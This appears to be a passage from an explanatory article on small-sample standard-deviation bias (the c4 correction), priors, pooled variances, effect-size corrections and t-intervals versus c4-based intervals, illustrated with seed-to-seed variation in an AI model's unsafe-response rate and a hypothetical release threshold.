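The shape of the distribution mattered more. Judged by its mean, the corrected estimate worked well for normal and uniform data, less well for Laplace data, and not at all for Student's t. The uncorrected estimate was too low on average for every shape, but its root mean square stayed close to the target. The kurtosis-adjusted rule worked better for moderately heavy tails, but not when the kurtosis was infinite. The user must also assume a value for the kurtosis, since four measurements are far too few to estimate it.

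With forty measurements, choosing between s and s/c4 makes almost no difference. When the true standard deviation was 0.158, s averaged 0.157 and s/c4 averaged 0.158, and both were within 20 percent of the true value in 89 percent of samples.

### Adding outside knowledge

The largest gains in the simulation came from information that was not in the sample. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a description of what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data. O'Hagan and Cox, whose priors Pernot and Berthet tested, wrote theirs so that the belief acts like extra measurements. The user supplies a guess at the variance, v. The mild prior then counts as four pseudo-measurements with that variance, and the strong prior as nine. In terms of σ, the formulas reduce to

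mild: √[(3v + Σ(x − x̄)²)/n]  strong: √[(8v + Σ(x − x̄)²)/(n + 5)]

The multipliers are 3 and 8 because four and nine measurements have three and eight degrees of freedom. The divisors are smaller than the total degrees of freedom, which makes the estimate larger to allow for the remaining uncertainty about σ.

Suppose the team in the worked example has trained similar models before and has a view of how much their unsafe rates vary between seeds:

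| Standard deviation expected beforehand | Mild prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.95 | 3.13 |
| 4 points | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| 8 points | 7.18 | 7.60 |

With the strong prior, the estimate depends more on the guess than on the five scores, which helps when the guess is good. In the simulation, the strong prior put 82 percent of estimates within 20 percent of the truth, two and a half times the share for s. But this was the best possible case, because the guess was exactly right. The Bayesian estimates with no prior information, a mild prior and a strong prior were all too low in the same share of samples, 19.1 percent, and their formulas give equal shares only if v is the true variance. If the prior standard deviation were half the true one, the strong prior's root mean square would be 0.37 instead of 0.55, and if it were double, 0.99, nearly twice the target. Pernot and Berthet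 warn that a badly chosen prior may take a lot of data to overcome.

A safety team could take its prior from earlier seeds of the same recipe on the same test. JCGM offers some support for this, noting that a standard deviation from a few repeats is not necessarily more reliable than one based on other evidence. But the prior can mislead when the recipe changes. The mathematics scores of the three training seeds in *Projected Distillation* had a standard deviation of 0.24. A strong prior from a steadier method, with a standard deviation of 0.02, would have lowered the estimate to 0.12 and hidden half of the instability that made the result worth reporting.

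### One paper with one set of seeds

Correcting a single standard deviation from three or five seeds will not make it noticeably more reliable. Readers can easily apply the correction themselves if the paper gives n and the divisor. The interval for σ is more informative because it shows how imprecise an estimate from so few seeds is.

Noise this large also undermines the common practice of judging one training method steadier than another because its ± is smaller. The standard test divides one variance by the other. For two methods with five seeds each, NIST's table gives a critical ratio of 9.60 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so one standard deviation must be more than 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant. That threshold is 6.2 times with three seeds each and twice with ten. A method whose error bar is half as long as another's may well be no steadier.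 Correcting both standard deviations doesn't change their ratio when the numbers of seeds are equal, because c4 cancels.

The bias matters once someone averages standard deviations from many sets of runs, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. If the sets are independent and have similar true standard deviations, the bias exceeds the noise in the average at about 33 sets of five seeds, 17 sets of three, or nine sets of two.

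## Correcting a standard deviation that describes spread

Sometimes a team may want to report the standard deviation as a result in its own right, to show how much the unsafe rate varies across seeds. A training recipe that usually produces a safe model but occasionally produces a dangerous one is a problem even if its average looks good. In the worked example, the 4.06 then describes the recipe's spread across seeds and isn't a margin of error on the 14 percent.

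The argument for c4 is strongest when the standard deviation describes spread, because readers take the reported value as an estimate of σ. With few runs, that estimate is too low on average, which makes the model's behaviour look more consistent than it is. For independent normal scores, the average shortfall as a fraction of σ depends only on n, so dividing by c4(n) removes the bias without extra computing time.

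A claim about how a training recipe behaves also covers future runs, and few people care about the spread of five particular models that nobody will deploy. If the standard deviation were meant to describe only those five runs, it would need no correction, and even dividing by n would be fine.

It is easier to dispute that the standard deviation should be corrected than that it is too low on average. R-bloggers' *How to de-Bias Standard Deviation Estimates* argues that other sources of noise shrink more slowly than this bias as samples grow, and that correcting it "just isn't worth the trouble". That is a fair judgement for one standard deviation from one set of seeds, since at five runs the noise in s is almost six times the bias. It is much less convincing for comparisons between standard deviations based on different numbers of runs, or for averages of many standard deviations.

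### Unequal seed counts

Research teams often run ten seeds of a baseline but only three of a new method that takes more compute. If both methods have the same σ and normal scores, s averages 0.886σ for the new method and 0.973σ for the baseline. The new method will look about 9 percent less variable because it had fewer runs. With two seeds against ten the gap is 18 percent, and with three against five it is 6 percent.

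The effect is modest in a single comparison. The method with three seeds has the smaller s 59 percent of the time instead of 50. Dividing each s by its own c4 reduces this to 53 percent, but not to 50, because c4 corrects the average of s and the distribution of s is skewed. If a team runs the same two methods on forty tests with equal σ and averages each method's standard deviations, the method with three seeds will look steadier about 85 percent of the time without the correction and close to half the time with it.

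Using the same number of runs for both methods avoids the problem without any correction. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, recommends this for very small samples when comparing variation under fixed conditions with variation under changed ones. But a team that already has ten baseline seeds and only three for the other method shouldn't discard seven to match, and c4 lets it use all ten. To test whether the two spreads differ at all, the team can use the variance-ratio test, which accounts for each sample's degrees of freedom and needs no correction.

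### Belz's reproducibility score

Belz, a natural language processing researcher at Dublin City University, made the best-known case for correcting small-sample standard deviations in machine learning in a 2021 paper. Belz takes definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, and treats reproducibility as the closeness of repeated measurements. The paper's main measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Belz writes that researchers "need to use de-biased sample estimators" because the field has so few repeated results.

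Belz's main example is a program that grades essays by people learning German, Italian or Czech. Five teams had published eight weighted F1 scores for it, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.726, 0.680, 0.680, 0.722, 0.728, 0.680, 0.732 and 0.681. Their mean is 0.7036 and their standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator, is 0.0251.

The paper describes two corrections. It replaces s with an "unbiased sample standard deviation", and then multiplies the coefficient of variation by 1 + 1/(4n), a factor that it takes from a biometry textbook by Sokal and Rohlf. The published figure is 3.818, and recomputing it from the eight scores shows what went into it:

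| Calculation | Coefficient of variation (percent) |
|---|---|
| s divided by the mean | 3.57 |
| With 1 + 1/(4n) only | 3.68 |
| With c4 only | 3.70 |
| With both | 3.82 |

Belz therefore applied both, and the published standard deviation of 0.0261 confirms it, since 0.0251/c4(8) is 0.0261.

But the two corrections remove the same bias. *Large Underestimation of Intraspecific Trait Variation and Its Improvements* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites a later edition of Sokal and Rohlf for the result that, with normal data, the ordinary coefficient of variation is too low by 1/(4n) of its value. NIST's *Coefficient of Variation*, a page of software documentation, likewise applies the factor to the ordinary sample standard deviation divided by the mean.

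The corrections overlap because both mainly correct the bias in s. For normal scores, s and the sample mean are independent, so the bias in their ratio comes from s, which is too low on average, and from one over the mean, which is slightly too high. With Belz's scores, the second effect is less than 0.02 percent, so almost all the bias in the coefficient of variation comes from s. The factor 1 + 1/(4n) is an approximation of 1/c4(n).

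| n | No correction | 1 + 1/(4n) only | c4 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.2% | −10.2% | 0 | +12.5% |
| 3 | −11.4% | −4.0% | 0 | +8.3% |
| 5 | −6.0% | −1.3% | 0 | +5.0% |
| 8 | −3.5% | −0.5% | 0 | +3.1% |

These are the average errors for normal scores with a small coefficient of variation. At eight runs, correcting twice is almost as inaccurate as not correcting, though it errs on the cautious side. Either correction alone would be better, and c4 is the more accurate of the two.

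### Later uses of the score

*Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022) tests the framework on 18 combinations of a system and an evaluation measure, each reproduced one to seven times. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) extends the framework to other types of result and keeps the small-sample coefficient of variation for single scores.

*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024) used it on a problem close to safety evaluation. Lorandi and Belz reran published tests of methods for controlling the topic, sentiment and toxicity of generated text, which gave them an original score and a new one for each measure. For one method, the share of non-toxic outputs was 90.7 percent originally and 96.9 percent in the rerun. The ordinary coefficient of variation for this pair is 4.67 percent, and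 dividing by c4 raises it to 5.86 percent. The paper reports 6.59 percent, which again includes both corrections.

They then averaged such figures over methods and measures, which is where a correction matters most. For the tests that controlled one attribute at a time, the average over 26 pairs was 1.154 percent. It would have been 1.03 percent with c4 alone and 0.82 percent with no correction.

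Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, use Belz's coefficient of variation for a different purpose. Their software compares 27 methods of algorithmic recourse, which tell a person what to change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. They use the coefficient to check their versions of these methods against the published results, because they say the ordinary one can look too optimistic in small samples. Their formula multiplies 1 + 1/(4n) by an "unbiased sample standard deviation" divided by the mean. If that standard deviation already includes the c4 correction, the formula corrects twice, as Belz's does. If "unbiased" only means dividing by n − 1, as it did in older versions of PyTorch, the formula is the textbook one and corrects once. The wording fits both readings, and their results differ by 25 percent for a sample of two scores.

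For safety scores, whether to use a coefficient of variation matters far more than which correction to apply. NIST warns that the coefficient is sensitive to small changes when the mean is near zero, and unsafe rates are often near zero. Lorandi and Belz's coefficient of 6.59 percent is for the share of outputs that were not toxic. The same calculation on the toxic shares, 9.3 and 3.1 percent, gives 99.7 percent. The two runs differ by 6.2 percentage points either way, so the standard deviation in percentage points would have been the same for the toxic and non-toxic shares.

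### Intervals that go below zero

Belz also gives 95 percent confidence intervals for σ, and some of them include negative values, even though a standard deviation can't be negative. One example uses human ratings of computer-written football reports, with one score from the original study and one from a repeat. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 6, and the interval for σ runs from −2.75 to 3.92 for clarity and from −3.26 to 4.65 for fluency. In another example, the interval for four weighings of an ancient neck ring runs from −0.04 to 0.90 grams.

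The intervals include negative values because Belz estimates a standard error for the standard deviation, then adds and subtracts a multiple of it taken from the t-distribution, as one would for a mean. This formula gives a negative lower end for any set of four or fewer scores that are not all identical.

The chi-square interval is never negative, and its upper limit is higher than Belz's. For the eight F1 scores it runs from 0.017 to 0.051, while Belz's runs from 0.01 to 0.04. For the four weighings it runs from 0.22 to 1.47 grams, so the upper limit is more than six times the lower one. Belz writes that one can be "reasonably confident" that the corrected coefficient of variation for those weighings is a good estimate. Labelling a figure "unbiased" can encourage such confidence by making an estimate from four numbers seem more reliable than it is.

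### Is the size of the bias known?

The argument for c4 also assumes that the size of the bias depends only on n, which requires the scores to be normally distributed. Belz's eight scores don't look normal, since four are 0.680 or 0.681 and the other four lie between 0.722 and 0.732. They also come from different code and computing environments, and two are averages over ten seeds.

Yang and colleagues give a formula, due to the econometrician Yong Bao, that adjusts the correction for the shape of the data. Distributions with two tight clusters have strongly negative excess kurtosis, which makes s vary less between samples and so reduces its bias. With the kurtosis of the eight scores, the formula leaves the coefficient of variation at 3.57 to two decimal places. This shows how much the case for 3.70 depends on the assumed shape, but eight scores are too few to estimate kurtosis well, so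 it doesn't prove that 3.57 is correct.

Extreme values cause the opposite problem, making the bias larger than c4 corrects for. Yang and colleagues measured how much traits such as leaf area vary within plant and animal species. In one set of tree data, coefficients of variation from samples of ten were on average more than 23 percent too low, whereas normal theory predicts less than 3 percent. Even with 20 measurements for every species, the ordinary coefficient ranked two species in the wrong order because it was more biased for one than for the other.

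### Averaging variances instead

If σ is the same on every test, pooling the variances across tests makes the c4 correction almost unnecessary. With 20 tests and three seeds each, the pooled standard deviation has 40 degrees of freedom and underestimates σ by only 0.6 percent on average.

If σ differs between tests, though, the pooled figure estimates the root mean square of the σ values, which can be far above their average. Suppose σ is 1 point on sixteen of the tests and 6 points on the other four. The average σ is 2.0 points, but the average variance is (16 × 1 + 4 × 36)/20 = 8, and its square root is 2.83. The pooled figure overstates the average spread by 41 percent, a much larger error than the one c4 corrects. In general,

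root mean square = average σ × √(1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the true σ values divided by their average. In this example v is 1. With three seeds per test, the pooled figure is further from the average σ than the uncorrected average of s is once v exceeds about 0.5.

Both targets are valid. The average σ describes how much a typical test varies between seeds. Calculating the uncertainty of a total score over all the tests requires the root mean square, because the variances of independent results add. That calculation should use the uncorrected s².

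The case for pooling is stronger when several methods are compared on a single test. In *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026) simulated experiments with two to ten treatments, such as different fertilisers, and two to ten repeats of each. They generated normal data with treatment variances that were either equal or differed by a factor of up to nine, and measured how far the pooled and separate standard deviations were from the true ones. The pooled standard deviation was closer when the variances were equal or similar, especially with two or three repeats. When the variances differed a lot, the separate ones became better as repeats increased, and the pooled ones were off by more than half in over 40 percent of the simulations.

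They advise pooling by default with two or three repeats, provided that no variance is likely to be more than about four times another. With four or five, they suggest pooling unless Levene's test, a standard check that copes fairly well with non-normal data, gives evidence of unequal variances. With six or more, they would follow the test result.

Gabbrielli and colleagues did not include a c4-corrected standard deviation, but the comparison is easy to calculate for equal variances. With five methods and three seeds each, an s calculated separately for each method misses σ by more than 50 percent in 33 percent of cases. Dividing s by c4 raises this rate to 35 percent, because it pushes some estimates that were already too high past the 50 percent limit. Pooling the five methods gives ten degrees of freedom and reduces the rate to 2 percent. A team that can justify assuming similar variances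 therefore gains far more from pooling than from c4.

### Effect sizes need a different correction

Some papers divide by the standard deviation instead of reporting it. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, so a d of 1 means the methods differ by one standard deviation of run-to-run variation. Dividing by s makes d too large on average, and correcting s with c4 only partly removes this bias.

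The reason is Jensen's inequality again. The graph of 1/s curves upwards, so the average of 1/s is higher than one over the average of s. For example, suppose σ is 4 and an unbiased estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 1/3, which is higher than the true 1/σ of 1/4. An underestimate of σ inflates the effect size more than an equally large overestimate shrinks it.

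For normal scores with k degrees of freedom, the average of σ/s is

E[σ/s] = √(k/2) Γ((k − 1)/2) / Γ(k/2)

Hedges' correction multiplies d by the inverse of the factor by which small samples inflate it on average. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives the usual approximation for this multiplier, 1 − 3/(4k − 1), where k is the degrees of freedom. For two methods with a pooled standard deviation, k is the total number of runs minus two. The paper warns that some published papers in its field use the wrong degrees of freedom.

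| Seeds per method | k | Average error in d using s | Using s/c4 | Hedges' factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +77% | +57% | 0.564 |
| 3 | 4 | +25% | +18% | 0.798 |
| 5 | 8 | +11% | +7% | 0.903 |
| 10 | 18 | +4% | +3% | 0.958 |

Here c4 removes between a quarter and a third of the bias. Suppose the rival model with an average unsafe rate of 17 percent also had five seeds, and the pooled s was 4.06 points. Cohen's d is then 3/4.06 = 0.74. Replacing s with s/c4(9) gives 0.72, and Hedges' correction gives 0.67. Applying Hedges' correction to the 0.72 would also correct the same bias twice.

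*PERMUTOOLS*, which describes a MATLAB statistics package, puts the upward bias at up to about 4 percent for samples smaller than 50. The bias is much larger than that for the numbers of seeds in the table, though the package applies Hedges' correction by default.

A reciprocal is more biased when its denominator is noisier. In *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates*, Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) convert the average time that five insects took to solve a maze into a speed by taking its reciprocal. The average time has a relative error of about 5 percent, and the bias in the speed is 0.2 percent. A standard deviation from five scores has a relative error of 36 percent, so its reciprocal is much more biased.

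Their general method works for ratios that have no ready-made correction. It simulates many sets of summary statistics from a model fitted to the data, calculates the ratio for each set, and estimates the bias as the average of these ratios minus the original ratio. Subtracting this bias from the original ratio gives the corrected one. With three seeds, though, the model depends on a very uncertain standard deviation.

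### What to print

Many of these problems arise because readers can't tell how a number was calculated. Lorandi and Belz say one of their main difficulties was working out what the averages and standard deviations in the original tables were computed over. Some of the ± figures in those tables show variation between combinations of attributes, such as a positive sentiment with a sports topic, rather than between repeated runs.

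To convert a standard deviation in either direction, a reader needs to know n, the divisor, and any correction already applied. If a paper reports ± 3.9 from five runs, the c4-corrected figure is 4.1 if the reported value used a divisor of n − 1, 4.6 if it used NumPy's default of n, and 3.9 if it already included the c4 correction. For three runs, the multiplier is 1.13 for a standard deviation that used n − 1 and 1.38 for one that used n.

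Reporting the uncorrected s, with n − 1 as the divisor, is the safer default. Most statistical formulas use it, including those for t-intervals, pooled variances and Hedges' correction, and anyone who wants to correct its bias can divide it by c4. A paper that reports s/c4 should name the correction, because "unbiased" alone could refer to either s or s/c4.

Reporting the raw scores is better still, and the scores from ten or fewer runs fit on one line. Readers can then use whichever divisor they prefer, pool variances across papers, and notice clusters like those in Belz's data. Gabbrielli and colleagues cite earlier advice to plot the individual points when there are only about three. A complete entry for the worked example would be "14.0 ± 4.1 percent (standard deviation over five training seeds, n − 1, no c4 correction; scores 12, 15, 9, 14, 20)."

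## Error bars on the mean: c4 or the t-distribution

A team that reports an average unsafe rate usually wants its error bar to show how far that average could be from the true mean, so it uses a standard error or a confidence interval. With five runs, a standard error computed from s is 6 percent too small on average, just as s is. A t-interval already allows for this bias, so there is no need to divide s by c4 when computing one. It also allows for the noise in s, which affects coverage much more than the bias does.

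### How the t-distribution arises

A team that knew σ would need only the normal distribution. The mean of n independent normal scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so

Z = (x̄ − μ)/(σ/√n)

is a standard normal variable, which lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95 percent of samples. The interval x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n therefore contains the true mean μ 95 percent of the time.

Replacing σ with s gives a different ratio:

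T = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) = Z/(s/σ) = Z/√(U/(n − 1))

Here U is the chi-square variable from the derivation of c4. For normal scores x̄ and s are independent, so T is a standard normal variable divided by an independent random quantity with a known distribution. W. S. Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published the distribution of this ratio in 1908 under the pen name Student. With k = n − 1 degrees of freedom, its density is

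f(t) = Γ((k + 1)/2) / [√(kπ) Γ(k/2)] × (1 + t²/k)^(−(k + 1)/2)

The t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution because T can be large either when the sample mean is far from the true mean or when s happens to be small.

With four degrees of freedom, T lies between −2.776 and 2.776 in 95 percent of samples, so the t-interval for five runs uses 2.776 as its multiplier. The distribution of T accounts for the full sampling distribution of s, so this multiplier already allows for the fact that s is below σ on average.

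Removing the bias in s would not be enough to give 95 percent coverage. If s equals rσ in a particular sample, the interval x̄ ± 1.96s/√n has a chance of 2Φ(1.96r) − 1 of containing the true mean, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Consider an estimate of σ that is half the true value in half of all samples and one and a half times the true value in the rest. It is unbiased, but the short intervals contain the true mean 67 percent of the time and the long ones 99.7 percent, which averages 83 percent. Coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so the long intervals gain less than the short ones lose, which is another case of Jensen's inequality.

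### Coverage of four intervals

The coverage of x̄ ± m·s/√n is the probability that T lies between −m and m. For small samples it has simple formulas:

- two runs: (2/π) arctan(m), with the angle in radians
- three runs: m/√(m² + 2)
- five runs: m(m² + 6)/(m² + 4)^(3/2)

The table gives the coverage of four intervals that a paper might label "95 percent", for independent normal scores. For any other number of runs n, the spreadsheet formula `=1-T.DIST.2T(m, n-1)` gives the coverage of an interval with multiplier m. With three runs and a multiplier of 1.96, the coverage is 1.96/√5.84, or 0.811.

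| n | 1.96 | 1.96/c4 | t | t/c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.895 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.955 |

Using c4 with the normal multiplier recovers only between a fifth and a quarter of the missing coverage at every sample size in the table, because it corrects the bias in s but not the noise. With five runs, correcting the bias raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09, and also allowing for the noise raises it to 2.78.

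The last column of the table corrects for the bias twice. The t-distribution describes a ratio with the ordinary s in its denominator, so the t multiplier is right only for the ordinary s. Using s/c4 instead makes the interval 6 percent too long at five runs and 25 percent too long at two. This mistake is fairly harmless, since it errs on the cautious side and raises coverage above 95 percent by at most about one percentage point.

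The opposite mistake is to combine the t multiplier with NumPy's default standard deviation, which divides by n. Coverage then falls to 0.932 with five runs and 0.928 with three.

Many papers print a bar of one standard error, which readers often take to have a 68 percent chance of containing the true mean. With two runs, the chance is only 50 percent. The standard error is then s/√2, which equals half the gap between the two scores, so the bar runs exactly from one score to the other. It contains the true mean only if the scores fall on opposite sides of that mean, which happens half the time for any symmetrical distribution. Dividing s by c4 raises the chance to 57 percent. With five runs, the chance is 63 percent without the correction and 65 percent with it.

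A paper that reports a standard error should leave it uncorrected so that readers can multiply it by the critical t value to get a confidence interval. If the reported figure already includes the c4 correction, they will unknowingly correct for the small sample twice.

### An invented safety limit

Suppose the team in the worked example is allowed to release its training recipe only if the upper end of a 95 percent interval for the mean unsafe rate is below 18 percent. The team measured a mean of 14 percent, with a standard error of 1.82 points. The third column of the table shows how often a recipe with a true mean of exactly 18 percent would pass. The last column shows how often a recipe with a true mean of 14 percent and a σ of 4 points would pass.

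| Multiplier | Upper end | Passes with a true mean of 18 | Passes with a true mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 17.6 | 6.1% | 63% |
| 1.96/c4 | 17.8 | 5.3% | 59% |
| t | 19.0 | 2.5% | 40% |
| t/c4 | 19.4 | 2.1% | 36% |

The recipe passes with the plain and c4 intervals but fails with the t-interval. Correcting the bias with c4 moves the upper end of the interval by 0.2 points, while switching to the t-distribution moves it by 1.5 points.

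A 95 percent interval should fall entirely below the true mean in 2.5 percent of samples. The plain interval does so more than twice as often, and the c4 interval is only slightly better. With two seeds, a recipe with a true mean exactly at the limit would pass 15 percent of the time under the plain rule and 12 percent under the c4 rule.

With the t-interval, a recipe comfortably below the limit would fail more often than it passed, as the last column shows. Running more seeds fixes this. With ten seeds, the same recipe would pass the t-based rule 80 percent of the time, and a recipe exactly at the limit would still pass only 2.5 percent of the time.

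The team also has to choose the exact rule before it sees the scores. A limit on unsafe responses concerns only the upper end, so the team could legitimately use a one-sided 95 percent bound instead, which puts the whole 5 percent risk on that side. The t multiplier is then 2.132 and the bound is 17.9, just inside the limit.

### The case for replacing t with c4

Huang (2025), in *Statistics Reform*, argues that textbooks and software should replace the t-interval with 1.96s/(c4√n) as a measure of uncertainty. Huang is a retired river-flow engineer who processed thousands of small samples, typically of about four measurements, and found that the t-distribution gave unrealistic results.

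Huang's first argument is that coverage is the wrong standard for judging a measure of uncertainty, because someone with a single set of measurements wants to know how precise that set is, and coverage doesn't tell them. The 95 percent describes the method that produces t-intervals, not any single interval, such as the one from 9.0 to 19.0 in the worked example.

The second argument is that t-intervals are far too wide in small samples. If σ is known, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96σ/√n either side of the mean. Huang treats this half-width as the true uncertainty and compares it with the average half-width of the t-interval, which is c4 × t × σ/√n. The t-interval's average half-width is 5.17 times the true one for two measurements, 1.95 times for three, 1.33 times for five and 1.03 times for thirty. For a 99 percent interval from two measurements, it is 19.7 times the true one. The 95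 percent half-width calculated with c4 averages 1.96σ/√n at every sample size.

*Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors* (D'Agostini, 1998) gives an example of how wide a t interval can be. Someone measures the size of a page twice and gets results 0.3 mm apart. The standard error is 0.15 mm, and the t multiplier for 99.9 percent coverage with one degree of freedom is 636.6, so the interval extends about 9.5 cm either side of the mean. D'Agostini remarks that "any carpenter would laugh" at this. With c4 and the normal multiplier of 3.29, the interval extends 0.62 mm either side.

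In another example, an Australian calibration laboratory calculated a higher t-based uncertainty for a thermometer's more precise range (37.39) than for its less precise one (35.07). The laboratory had combined several sources of error with the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, which gives the total an effective number of degrees of freedom. Huang reproduces the effect in a simpler case, where four readings have a standard deviation of 3 and the final result also includes an independent error with a known standard deviation. As the known standard deviation rises from zero to 0.9, the t-based half-width falls from about 4.8 to 4.4, so adding a source of error makes the result look more certain. With c4 and the normal multiplier, the half-width rises steadily.

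Huang also proposes replacing the two-sample t-test, the standard check of whether two means differ, with several other statistics. One is the chance that a random result from one group exceeds a random result from the other, which for normal data is calculated using s/c4. Suppose the rival model with a mean unsafe rate of 17 percent had five seeds and the same s of 4.06. A random run of the rival model would then have a higher unsafe rate than a random run of the first model 69 percent of the time, or 70 percent without c4. A t-interval for the difference between the two means runs from −2.9 to 8.9 points. A team could usefully report both results, since the 69 percent describes individual runs and the t-interval describes averages. The 69 percent also needs an interval, because it is estimated from ten scores.

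### The streamflow standard

Huang correctly adds that an international standard for measuring rivers, ISO's *Hydrometry. Acoustic Doppler profiler* (2021), has adopted the c4 method. The British standards catalogue lists the standard as current but under review. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Hydrometry* (2024) reproduces it without technical changes.

In this procedure, a boat carries an acoustic instrument back and forth across a river, and each crossing gives one estimate of the flow. The crew makes at least two crossings, in opposite directions, lasting at least 720 seconds in total. They then calculate 1.96s/(c4√n), where n is the number of crossings, and accept the average flow if the result is at most 4.09 percent of that average. Otherwise they make two more crossings and recalculate, repeating until the result is within this limit.

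Huang's argument is strongest for this rule. Suppose the flow estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. The true value of 1.96σ/√n for two crossings is then 2.1 percent, about half the permitted maximum. After two crossings, a crew using c4 would accept the measurement 88 percent of the time, while a crew using the t multiplier of 12.7 would accept it only 24 percent of the time and would waste most of its effort repeating good measurements.

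The c4 rule, in contrast, is lenient. If the standard deviation were 5 percent, the true figure for two crossings would be 6.9 percent, and the measurement would still pass 36 percent of the time. The standard warns that two crossings can agree by chance and gives this as a reason for its 720-second minimum. It also states that the criterion controls only random error.

The standard calls the calculated quantity an expanded uncertainty and labels it U95, but the accepted averages will be within U95 of the true flow less than 95 percent of the time. With a fixed two crossings, coverage is 75 percent. The stopping rule lowers it further, because the crew stops as soon as s is small, which sometimes happens by luck. The standard therefore supports using c4 to decide when a measurement is repeatable enough, but not to calculate a 95 percent interval.

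### The case for keeping t

Coverage and unbiasedness both describe how a method performs over many repeated samples, not how accurate a single result is. In the worked example, the unbiased estimate of 4.32 could still be far from the true value, just as the 95 percent interval from 9.0 to 19.0 could miss the true mean. If that is a reason to reject the t-interval, it is also a reason to reject c4.

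Correct average coverage is also more useful than correct average length. A team that relies on 95 percent t-intervals for a hundred unrelated results can expect about five of them to miss the true mean. With c4 intervals from two seeds each, it could expect about 25 misses. The correct average length would not help the team much, because the misses would come mainly from the intervals that were too short.

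In the page example, the interval of ±0.62 mm looks reasonable, but it uses the multiplier for 99.9 percent coverage with a method that achieves only 85 percent for two normally distributed measurements. The method misses the true mean about 150 times as often as a 99.9 percent interval should. Achieving 99.9 percent coverage would require an interval of at least 636.6 standard errors on either side of the mean. Without outside knowledge, two measurements contain too little information to support such high confidence in a narrower interval.

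Carpenters laugh because they know roughly how accurate a ruler is, and D'Agostini resolves the example the same way. His paper doesn't mention c4. He objects to a standard Bayesian assumption that leads to the t-distribution, namely that a σ of a micrometre is as plausible beforehand as a σ of a centimetre. For a measurement where errors of about 1 mm are normal, he suggests a prior that puts σ between 0.5 and 2.2 mm with about 95 percent probability. He argues that with only a few observations, existing knowledge matters more than the standard deviation of the data.

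The c4 interval ignores this knowledge too, so it is narrower than any carpenter would believe when the two measurements happen to agree closely. If they had differed by 0.01 mm, the 99.9 percent c4 interval would extend 0.02 mm either side of the mean, about a quarter of the thickness of a human hair.

Comparing the t-interval with 1.96σ/√n also assumes that the team could have known σ. The t-interval is wider because σ is unknown, and it is still unknown after dividing by c4. The thermometer example is a fair criticism of the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, which is an approximation, but it doesn't show a defect in the t-distribution. If the laboratory combined the full distributions, a t for the readings and a normal for the known error, the interval could only widen, because adding an independent symmetrical error spreads the total further out.

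Huang also argues that sample means follow a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem, and that nothing justifies using a t-distribution for them. The premise is right for normal data, but the t-distribution describes the ratio T, not the mean itself. Křen makes a similar objection, that with two measurements the t-distribution is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, yet anyone can calculate the mean of two measurements. The Cauchy distribution is again that of T, and for normal data the average of the two measurements is still normally distributed.

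Křen nevertheless undermines the case for c4 as a replacement. He rejects the t-distribution and cites Huang's work, but warns that correcting the average bias doesn't protect against an underestimate in a single small sample. In his simulations with two measurements, 5 percent of corrected standard deviations were still less than a twelfth of the true value. He therefore proposes a further safety factor, about 2.3 for five measurements. Combined with c4 and the normal multiplier of 1.96, this gives an overall multiplier of 4.8, well above the t-distribution's 2.78.

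### Estimating precision or limiting error

Huang argues that the coverage figures are irrelevant because the c4 method is meant to estimate 1.96σ/√n, not to produce intervals that contain the true mean at a stated rate. On this view, the two approaches are "mutually incompatible and incommensurable", so one cannot judge either by the other's standard.

This answer is consistent. Both sides accept the mathematics, including every number in the coverage table, but they disagree about what the error bar is for. If it is meant to estimate how precise a measuring process is, c4 makes that estimate right on average, and the t-interval is a poor tool because it was designed for something else. If it is meant to give a range for the true mean with a known risk of error, the t-interval does so for normal data and the c4 interval does not.

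A team that sets coverage aside can no longer call the result a 95 percent interval, because the 95 percent refers to coverage. The number 1.96 then has no special status, and the bar is just 1.96 estimated standard errors long. The team could describe it that way without misleading anyone. NeurIPS already asks authors, in its checklist, to explain how they calculated their error bars.

River crews mainly want to know whether their measurements are repeatable enough, and they can make more crossings if not. Whether a recipe meets a safety limit, or one model is safer than another, depends on the true means, and wrongly passing an unsafe recipe has consequences. These decisions need a known error rate, which for a handful of normally distributed scores means using the t-distribution.

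The width of the t-interval remains a real problem at two or three seeds, and the way to reduce it is to learn more about σ. Suppose the team had ten runs of an earlier version of its model, with a different mean unsafe rate but a standard deviation of 4 points. If the new version plausibly varies by the same amount, the team can pool the two variances:

(9 × 4² + 4 × 4.06²)/13 = 16.2

The pooled standard deviation is 4.02, barely different from 4.06, but it has 13 degrees of freedom instead of four. The t multiplier therefore falls from 2.776 to 2.160, and the upper end of the interval falls from 19.0 to 17.9, which is within the limit of 18. The added information about σ changes the verdict, which c4 could not do. The result assumes that σ is the same for both versions, and the team should justify that assumption in advance.

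### The measurement guide

For repeated measurements, the international measurement guide recommends reporting the "standard uncertainty", s/√n, without c4, and multiplying it by a t value only when an interval is needed.

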